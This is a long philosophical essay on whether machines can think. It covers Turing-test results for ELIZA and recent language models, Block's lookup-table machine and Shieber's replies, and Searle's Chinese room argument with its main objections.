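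Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He was forecasting how far machines would get, not setting a standard for a thinking machine, though people sometimes treat the figure as a pass mark of 30%.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, reads the game as a way to consider when we would take something to be intelligent, which he thinks matters more than what intelligence really is. But the replacement question has to be a good one. Stuart Shieber (2007), another computer scientist, points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that nobody would accept a test of calculating square roots instead. The obvious complaint is that square roots have little to do with thinking, so we can't judge the replacement without going back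 to the original question.

Turing defended conversation as a test of intelligence by comparing it to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. A student can memorise answers to the questions she expects, but the examiner can always ask one she didn't expect.

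### ELIZA and the gullible judge

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist and needed only about two hundred lines of code. Block explains its tricks in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). ELIZA looked for keywords and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if a woman typed that her father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. It swapped "you" and "I" to turn remarks into questions. It stored sentences containing "my", so if she had said earlier that her boyfriend made her come there, and her latest remark contained no keyword, ELIZA might ask whether the new remark had anything to do with her boyfriend. When everything else failed, it used a stock line, such as asking which of them was the psychiatrist.

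Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. The program seldom fooled people for long if they set out to test it, but Block expected that a more elaborate set of tricks might fool almost any judge. It would be strange if a machine's ability to think depended on how gullible its judges are. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine.

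### Language models take the test

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a simplified version of the test, in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran Turing's harder version, in which the judge can compare the machine with a person directly. They had released the first results in 2025. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that the researchers randomly assigned 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online survey platform to ask or answer questions. Each judge had five minutes to question a person and a machine side by side on a split screen.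 In one prompt, the researchers told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. In a "persona" prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a later run, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes.

| System | Persona? | Minutes | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% |
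| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the judges could only guess. GPT-4.5 scored 73%. The judges were detecting a real difference between the model and the people, since anyone who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time, but they were wrong about which was human. According to Dolan, most judges made small talk, and they took typing errors, ignorance of a subject and an informal manner as signs of a person.

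The scores don't track intelligence very well. Giving GPT-4.5 a description of a character to play doubled its score without changing any of its parameters. GPT-4o can write working software, yet it did slightly worse than ELIZA, which can only rearrange sentences. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". He adds that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. One could count that as a gap in their intelligence, although many intelligent people would also need advice on how to pass for someone very different from themselves.

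Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B fulfilled Turing's forecast, about 25 years after the date he gave. Judges correctly identified the human only 64% and 62% of the time, respectively.

Other researchers have since tried other languages and speech. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took no speech system for a human more than 38% of the time, while they recognised human speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. A poor synthetic voice could explain that failure, and Turing had everyone type so that voices would not influence the judge. In the largest study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The six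 tasks included conversation, captioning images and estimating colours.

Rapaport argues that it makes little sense to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are many such tests and they depend on the judge. A credulous judge has a friendly chat, while an incredulous one who knows the technology probes for weaknesses. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly chatted. Their results are good evidence that a suitably prompted model can pass for a person in a short text conversation with an ordinary judge, but not that it could fool an expert who spent an hour trying to expose it.

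### Block's repaired definition

Block began by repairing the idea behind the test, because he wanted to refute the best possible version of it. Better judges would not have satisfied him.

Defining intelligence as passing the test would count a machine that passed by luck as intelligent and a person who failed because of a broken keyboard as unintelligent. It is better to define it as a disposition to pass. To avoid relying on gullible or prejudiced judges, Block assumed that someone could specify what makes a reply sensible purely in terms of behaviour. He doubted that anyone could, and called the assumption an enormous concession to behaviourism. Finally, he replaced the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person can't answer, and an intelligent machine might decide that it was safer to play dumb, but both still have the capacity to answer. The revised definition equates conversational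 intelligence with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism. The perfect-actor objection, for example, is that people can hide or fake pain, so being in pain can't just be a matter of groaning at the right moments. But it's hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly, on every subject, without being intelligent. Block tried to describe an unintelligent machine that could.

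### The string-searching machine

1. Consider everything that two people could type to each other in an hour, taking turns. There are only so many characters on a keyboard and so many anyone can type in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the second party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might record what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
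3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

If the judge asks whether Aunt Bertha likes dogs, the machine might pick a conversation in which she says that she did until one ate her hat. If the judge then asks what sort of hat it was, the machine searches for conversations that start with exactly those three sentences and finds one in which she says it was straw, all without working out anything about dogs or hats.

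Block's argument can be set out as follows.

1. If the repaired definition is correct, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent.
2. The string-searching machine can do this.
3. The string-searching machine is not intelligent.
4. So the repaired definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block called this conclusion psychologism. He said the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

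Block argued that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own and not its designers', just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. But if the string-searching machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation and put it in the list. Lovelace's remark that a machine cannot originate anything is true of this machine.

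The argument does not depend on the programmers, though. Block thought the machine would be just as stupid if the list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because its processing would still be so elementary.

A second objection is that Block was changing the meaning of "intelligent", a word we normally apply on the basis of what people say and do. He replied with a story about a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, waits for the reply, and plays it on the first board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones looks like a genius until somebody learns his method, which he got from a comic book. So we already accept that excellent performance can be misleading. Shieber wrote a six-line program that does the same thing to two Turing-test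 judges by sending each one's messages to the other.

Block used an example about Martians to argue that psychologism isn't a prejudice in favour of human brains. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films. Then psychologists from both planets find that the two species think by very different methods. One might draw inferences directly from the sentences of its language, for example, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. It would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism rules out some kinds of processing, such as looking up whole conversations, but it doesn't require any particular kind. Functionalists can accept this, because a machine that only searches a list has hardly any inner states with causal roles.

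Block said the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and that this richness perhaps has to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He admitted he couldn't say much more. He compared his position to rejecting a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which one can do without knowing what life is. That's fair enough as a refutation, but it gives us little guidance about systems such as language models, which may neither look up whole conversations nor work the way people do.

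Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is not intelligent but holds that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The example would then support a version of behaviourism. For this to work, there must be something wrong with the machine's behaviour. A judge might, for instance, ask about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have known. Block's answer was that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could make the machine answer like a castaway.

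Block also described a robot whose list covers every possible sequence of sights and sounds, in enough detail that adding more would make no difference to behaviour. Its replies could fit whatever was happening around it. The robot would still stop when its list ran out, but people also stop when they die. If the list can be any size, it's hard to find a difference in behaviour that would always distinguish the machine from a person.

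### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block gave an estimate of the size of the list. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had calculated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 such sentences, the number of possible strings is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

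The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is. If that account misclassifies an imaginary machine, it is wrong, even if the laws of physics rule the machine out.

He also thought that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a shorter list and some of ELIZA's tricks. A vocabulary of 850 words is supposedly enough for ordinary conversation, and most people would get bored in an hour-long test, misread questions and ramble. But he conceded that tricks like ELIZA's only postpone the explosion in the size of the list.

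The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this gives up behaviourism, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. That seems right, but such a condition may still have consequences that a judge can detect from the outside, and Shieber set out to show that this one does.

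### From a few replies to a general capacity

A judge sees only a small sample of the replies a machine could give, and even random typing might produce a few good ones. Shieber dealt with this problem by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science.

Suppose Peter claims to know that two complicated networks of dots and lines have different structures. Victoria can't tell, so she secretly picks one at random, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ and Peter is good enough at comparing networks, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and the probability of k correct guesses in a row is 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a billion for thirty rounds. Thirty correct answers would therefore leave Victoria very little room for doubt, though they wouldn't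 be a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber reasoned about conversations in a similar way. Say that a machine has a general capacity to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k conversations at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than

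e^(−k/16).

For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

The conversations have to be a random sample, or at least hard to predict. Shieber warned about "cooked" demonstrations, in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well. A transcript of one looks the same as a transcript of a fair test, so only the person who chose the questions gets much evidence from the answers. Small talk is also a weak test, because it covers a tiny fraction of possible conversations, and a machine with a modest list of common openings might do well at it.

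### How long a list could last

The string-searching machine can converse up to its time limit, so random questions won't expose it unless its list runs out. Shieber therefore calculated how soon the largest list that could fit in the universe would run out.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each extra bit in what the judge says doubles the number of conversations the list has to cover. So a machine that can store S bits can cover only about log₂ S bits of conversation.

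To find the largest possible S, Shieber assumed that one could store a bit in every cube of space with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is about the smallest length that has any meaning in current physics. That gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. He put the volume of the universe that could affect us at no more than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. He also assumed that English carries about five bits of information per word and that people speak 200 words a minute. Then

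log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 bits ≈ 133 words ≈ 40 seconds.

So a machine that used the whole universe as its memory could not get through one minute of unrestricted conversation. Even if the physics is badly wrong and the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the list would still run out after about 800 words. Block had speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that his tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that work on quantum gravity implies a limit on the information a region can hold, however finely matter divides.

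A reply stored on the far side of the universe would also take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore required the machine to be small enough for a signal to cross it before the conversation ends. This lowers his estimate from about 37 seconds to 27, and the result no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density, a terabit per cubic centimetre, could keep up a conversation for 5.6 seconds. Shieber concluded that a test this short is not a Turing test.

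The same calculation applies to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, and log₂ of that number is about 43. If the model were simply a list of replies, it would run out after eight or nine words, but it did as well as people for fifteen minutes. It is therefore not Block's machine, however many passages it can recite from its training text.

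In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead uses the list to argue that nothing in the theory of what computers can compute, including Gödel's theorem, prevents a machine from passing the Turing test. He assumes that two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length is finite, so there is a program that always replies exactly as a given person would.

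Anyone who thinks that no machine can pass the test, as Penrose's argument would suggest, must claim that passing takes too many resources, not that it is impossible in principle. Computer scientists distinguish resources that grow as a power of the problem's size n, such as n², from those that grow exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The claim would have to be that every program that passes needs exponential resources, as the list does. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this, and the language models that now pass short tests are evidence against it.

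Some critics of Searle go further and say that a compact program could pass the test only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but notes the awkward implication that a small program would have a mind because it was small, while a gigantic list with exactly the same replies would have none. He is reluctant to take a position on whether efficiency could matter that much. The critics could instead make the weaker claim that compactness makes it more likely that a program reasons, because it rules out memorising.

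### Definition and evidence

Shieber contrasts faking an illness with faking fluency. Victoria may be right that Peter is only pretending to be ill so that he can stay off school, because an illness is more than its symptoms. But if Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense for her to say that he is faking his fluency, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. Behaviourists think that intelligence is like fluency. Block's machine is a good reason to think that it is more like illness. Even so, behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence, just as symptoms can be good evidence of an illness and the jeweller's acid test is good evidence of gold.

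Block and Shieber can therefore both be correct. Intelligence does not consist in the capacity to converse, since an imaginary machine that looks up its answers could converse without being intelligent. No real machine could get through a few minutes of unpredictable questions this way, so the fact that we can imagine one is no reason to distrust the test. Shieber allows that some other objection might still succeed. Block had suggested one himself, based on a computer that contains a description of all your nerve cells and calculates what your fingers would type next. It needs no list of answers, and Block thought it was arguably not intelligent, although he later told Shieber that this went too far.

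The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that we treat passing the Turing test as evidence of intelligence, which later discoveries could outweigh. On this view, the strength of the evidence depends on which other explanations the questions have ruled out. An examiner who keeps asking for reasons and then changes the problem can rule out much more than five minutes of small talk, which a machine might get through with a well-chosen persona. The philosopher Douglas Stalker replied to Moor that there is always a better explanation of a machine's success, which is that it is following a program. But this is an alternative to intelligence only if following a program can't be a way of thinking, and no number of passed tests will change the mind of someone who already believes that it can't.

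## The Chinese room and the gap between symbols and meaning

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that a program alone can't produce understanding. Searle was arguing against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them.

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, even though that isn't in the story, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's program could answer too, because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in a restaurant. Searle thought the program understood nothing about restaurants,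 and he wanted an argument that would apply to every other program too.

### What happens in the room

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but he has three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which ones to hand back in response to the third batch. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch "a script," the second "a story," the third "questions," the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers."

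Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers are equally good in both languages. But while he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, he doesn't even know that the Chinese symbols tell a story.

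The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's thought experiment could use any language the man doesn't know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises Searle for presenting Chinese, which has 1.3 billion native speakers, as unintelligible.

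Searle's argument is more ambitious than Block's because the man in the room can follow any program, however rich its processing. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that his rule book can't be just a list of replies, because someone might ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book can cover every case only if it contains a method of multiplying. This doesn't refute Searle, since the man could carry out the method without knowing that the marks stood for numbers.

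### From the story to a general argument

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in a form that doesn't mention Chinese.

1. Computer programs are syntactic. They specify what to do with symbols by their form, without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought about an election is about that election.
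3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs are not the same thing as minds, and are not enough to produce them.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, complained that premise 3 carries 90 percent of the weight of a conclusion almost identical to it. Searle thought the premise was at one level true by definition. He also supported it by pointing out that symbols can stand for anything. The man in the room could treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone watching through the window took them for stock market predictions. The symbols' shapes don't make either reading correct, just as the pattern 1010110 isn't inherently a number or a letter.

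If premise 3 means only that shapes don't determine their own meaning, it is true. But a computer running a program is a physical system in which some voltages cause others, not just a set of shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers mocked this gap in 1996 with a parallel argument that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

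Searle needs the story to support premise 3. In the room, someone is actually running the program, and there still seems to be no understanding of Chinese. In the sense Searle needs, the premise is therefore only as secure as the judgment that nothing in the working room understands Chinese.

Searle replied that physical causes can't help strong AI, because its supporters say it doesn't matter what a computer is made of. But supporters can appeal to causes as well as symbols without requiring a particular material. Chips, water pipes and beer cans could all share a pattern of causes in which each state brings about the next one the program requires, whatever the input. Searle later claimed that one could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. His critics answered that the wall lacks this pattern, because it wouldn't do what the program requires if the input were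 different.

### The man and the system

The most common objection is the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. He is like a computer's processor, just one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't either. Searle was embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with bits of paper, form something that does.

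But what is true of a person need not be true of everything inside him. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the example of catching a cricket ball, which we manage because parts of our brains solve tensor equations, even though most of us couldn't solve one ourselves. Similarly, something in the man who has memorised the rules might understand Chinese although he doesn't.

Searle had considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is certainly all the man knows about the Chinese symbols, but the two sides disagree about whether the system that answers the questions knows more.

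A chess example makes the systems reply look less absurd. In 1948 Turing described a chess program he had written for a person to follow by hand. The person didn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the marks on the paper were moves. Suppose such a person beats you. He can't play chess, but something parried your threats and trapped your queen, so it isn't silly to say that the man and the instructions together can play.

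Searle also argued that the systems reply would make minds far too common. He said it would imply that a stomach understands something, since one can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as the input. He quoted the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle thought a theory with this result could not explain what distinguishes minds from everything else. But supporters of the systems reply credit understanding only to a system that runs the right program. Nobody can tell a stomach a new story and get answers about it, unless they invent a new way of reading its output for every question.

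Some critics give what philosophers call the virtual mind reply. They say that the running program creates a further mind, a little as a games console creates characters, and that this mind understands Chinese even though neither the man nor the whole room does. The philosopher David Cole pointed out that if people asked the room personal questions, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers wouldn't be true of Searle. The program might also converse in Korean as a speaker with different memories and opinions, and the two speakers might each deny knowing the other's language. Cole concluded that if running the program creates a mind, it isn't Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that the mind doesn't exist. Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the consciousness of the person running the program.

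The answers to Cole's questions may describe a consistent character, but that doesn't show that there is another mind. Characters in a novel also have heights and eat breakfast. The comparison isn't perfect, because a novelist understands the dialogue she writes and the man in the room doesn't.

Searle accused his critics of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand Chinese. He was right that they hadn't proved that it does. But he offered the room as a counterexample to strong AI, so he has to show that nothing in it understands Chinese, and he has shown this only for the man.

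### Robots and water pipes

Schank's program had no way to see a hamburger. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand the word "hamburger" if it controlled a robot that could find hamburgers with a camera and pick them up with its arms.

Searle gave two answers to the robot reply. First, anyone who makes it has admitted that manipulating symbols is not enough, since the robot also has causal connections to the world. Second, those connections don't help, because we can put the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols.

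The first answer is correct. If understanding requires contact with the world, strong AI as Searle defined it is false, although a computer might still serve as a robot's brain. The second answer is weaker. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of causal connection, which doesn't mean that every kind is wrong. The cells in your visual cortex receive only impulses from other cells, yet you can still see a hamburger. If meaning depends on connections between symbols and things, those connections have to exist, but no part of the system, including the man, has to know about them. The symbol grounding problem is the question of whether words need such connections to mean anything.

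In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. Supporters of the reply argue that if the machine doesn't understand the story, we have no reason to say that she does.

Searle thought this was an odd claim for a supporter of strong AI to make, because strong AI had assumed that one could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined the man operating a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The program tells him which valves to open, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the formal structure of the nerve firings but lack the power of real nerve cells to produce mental states.

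The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the water-pipe version relies on different evidence from the original room. Searle could report from inside the room that he understood nothing. Nobody can report from inside the pipes, so we have to rely on a feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things, even though brains don't look as if they understand anything either. Leibniz similarly relied on what a visitor to his mill would fail to see.

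The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. He suggested that, if Searle is right, you would probably keep talking exactly as you do now but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this result, but it is strange because nothing you said would ever reveal the change.

### How we know that other people understand

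We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do, and according to the other minds reply, we should judge a computer the same way. Searle replied that his question was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that understanding can't be just running a program with the right output, because the man in the room does that without understanding Chinese.

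Searle was entitled to distinguish between what a mind is and how we detect one, just as we distinguish between what gold is and how a jeweller tests for it. But he also used behaviour as evidence when it suited him. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "irresistible" to think that it had thoughts about the world, until we found out that a formal program explained its behaviour. He said that we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He even allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have mental states. We would have to judge that mainly by their behaviour.

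Searle treats the robot differently because its program already explains what it does. But this is a good reason only if a program and understanding are rival explanations, which the Chinese room was supposed to prove.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an objection from evolution. Natural selection works on behaviour, so if a creature that merely processed symbols could behave just as well as one that understood them, understanding would bring no advantage, and it would be hard to explain why we have it. I don't think this would trouble Searle much.

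Evolution is limited to the materials at hand. If nerve cells can produce such behaviour only through understanding, then selection for the behaviour will also produce understanding, even if a computer could get the same result without it. Similarly, aircraft fly without the feathers that birds evolved.

### Speed and scale

A program that can hold a conversation is much bigger than the book and few baskets of symbols that are easy to picture in the Chinese room. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which did as well as people in a Turing test, has 405 billion parameters and needs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of them to produce a single token. A man doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 26,000 years per token. To work without the book, he would first have to memorise the parameters, which would take another 13,000 years at one a second.

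Several critics think that our intuitions about a system like this are worthless. Churchland and Churchland compare the Chinese room to a "luminous room". In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have waved a magnet about in a dark room, seen no light, and concluded that Maxwell was wrong. But the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. Their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low for us to see, so the experiment shows nothing about what light is.

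Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas formal symbols can only cause the next step of the program. This again raises the question of whether a running program is anything more than formal symbols.

Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to react is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that slowness doesn't rule out thought. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. That seems right, so a difference in speed alone doesn't explain how a fast computer could understand Chinese if the room doesn't.

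Scale gives us a reason to distrust our intuition that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, because nobody has any experience of a man and a rule book that could really answer questions in Chinese. But we can still be just as confident that the man himself doesn't understand it, and doubting our intuition about the system is not a reason to believe that the system understands.

### Storms, sums and hearts

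Searle saw no reason to think that a computer simulation of understanding really understands anything. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. Even a perfect simulation of digestion won't digest a pizza.

The usual reply is that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate. A simulated storm produces numbers that describe water, but a program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill produces the same correct total a clerk would, and the customer can pay it. A simulated chess game likewise has a real winner.

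Searle would say that the computer prints "4" without knowing that it means 4. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and that we add by using them. They may be right that the machine doesn't understand arithmetic, but its answer is still a real answer, whereas the simulated rain isn't real rain.

Chalmers proposed as a general rule that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that kind of thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Simulated rain fails this test because rain has to be water. The material doesn't always matter, since an artificial heart made of plastic can do a heart's job by pumping blood round the body. Even an accurate picture of a heart on a screen can't do that job, because no blood goes through it.

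Whether a computer can really understand, or only simulate understanding, depends on what understanding is. If it means grasping something well enough to use it correctly in new cases, then it consists of taking in questions and producing answers and inferences, which a computer can really do, just as it can really do a sum. If understanding also requires conscious experience, a computer might only simulate it, as it can simulate digestion without digesting anything, because nobody knows whether experience depends only on how a system is organised.

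Searle later emphasised conscious experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying in 1992 that the mind consists of conscious experiences "right down to the ground". By 2010 he described the Chinese room as a demonstration about consciousness as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support a conclusion about consciousness. Someone who thinks a system could understand Chinese without feeling anything will not accept that the man's lack of a feeling of understanding settles the question.

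The rainstorm example is therefore a good reason not to assume that every simulation is the real thing. But it can't show that simulated understanding isn't real understanding unless we already know that understanding is like rain in this respect.

### The causal powers of brains

Searle did not believe that only living things can think. He said that brains are machines that think, and that for all we know people might one day build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

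1. Brains cause minds.
2. So anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
3. Running a program is not enough to give something those powers.

He gave thirst as an example. Angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, and makes certain nerve cells fire, which causes at least some kinds of thirst. A computer could simulate the whole process without being thirsty.

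Searle called the second step trivial. He compared it to saying that an electric engine must be at least as powerful as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. But he never said which of the brain's powers matter. Churchland and Churchland point out that a thinking machine wouldn't need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting, just as an aircraft doesn't need a bird's ability to lay eggs. They describe an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology built from electronic circuits. The output was very similar to that of the real organs, although the circuits contained none of the chemicals that nerve cells use.

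Searle's theory gives us no way to find out whether a silicon device has the right powers for understanding. His own comparisons involve things we can test. We can measure an engine's power without considering how it works. He also compared asking whether Martians could think to asking whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll, which a biologist could settle by checking whether the plant made sugar. The obvious test for understanding is whether the system uses words intelligently, but Searle didn't accept that as proof.

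Searle could reasonably say that neuroscience is young and that we will find out in time. But until we do, the only support for step 3 is the Chinese room. A functionalist can accept the first two steps and say that the causal powers that matter come from how the brain is organised.

### Networks without a rule book

Schank's team wrote their restaurant script by hand, whereas a language model learns to predict Chinese from examples, without anyone writing rules for the language into it. Churchland and Churchland argued in 1990, for a similar reason, that Searle's argument doesn't apply to neural networks. They agreed with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but thought it was the wrong kind of computer. A network turns one pattern of activity into another, and manipulating symbols is at most one of the skills it might learn.

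Searle replied with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English. Each does the job of one or more parts of a neural network, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the group as a whole to learn what the words mean. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

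Churchland and Churchland answered that no nerve cell understands English either, although a whole brain can. They also calculated that a gym with a person for every connection in a human brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that if somebody did build such a system, we should expect it to think.

Searle also made a better argument than the gym, which is that one processor, working step by step, can compute anything a parallel network of this kind can. Language models run on digital computers, so a man with enough time could do all their arithmetic by hand, and he would learn no Chinese from it. If the Chinese room argument is sound, it applies to language models too.

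Copeland objected to this extension using Searle's own example of a simulated rainstorm. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but that doesn't show that real storms are dry. Likewise, if a man simulates a neural network without understanding Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network itself wouldn't understand it. This is correct, but it helps only if the network's physical construction matters to understanding. It can't defend the claim that running the right program is enough, since the man runs that program too.

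Searle said that any meaning in a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of the people who program and use it. Schank's programmers knew which symbol in their script stood for a hamburger. The numbers inside a language model come from training, and nobody decided what they should stand for. If they stand for anything, it must be because of how the model learned them or how it uses them.

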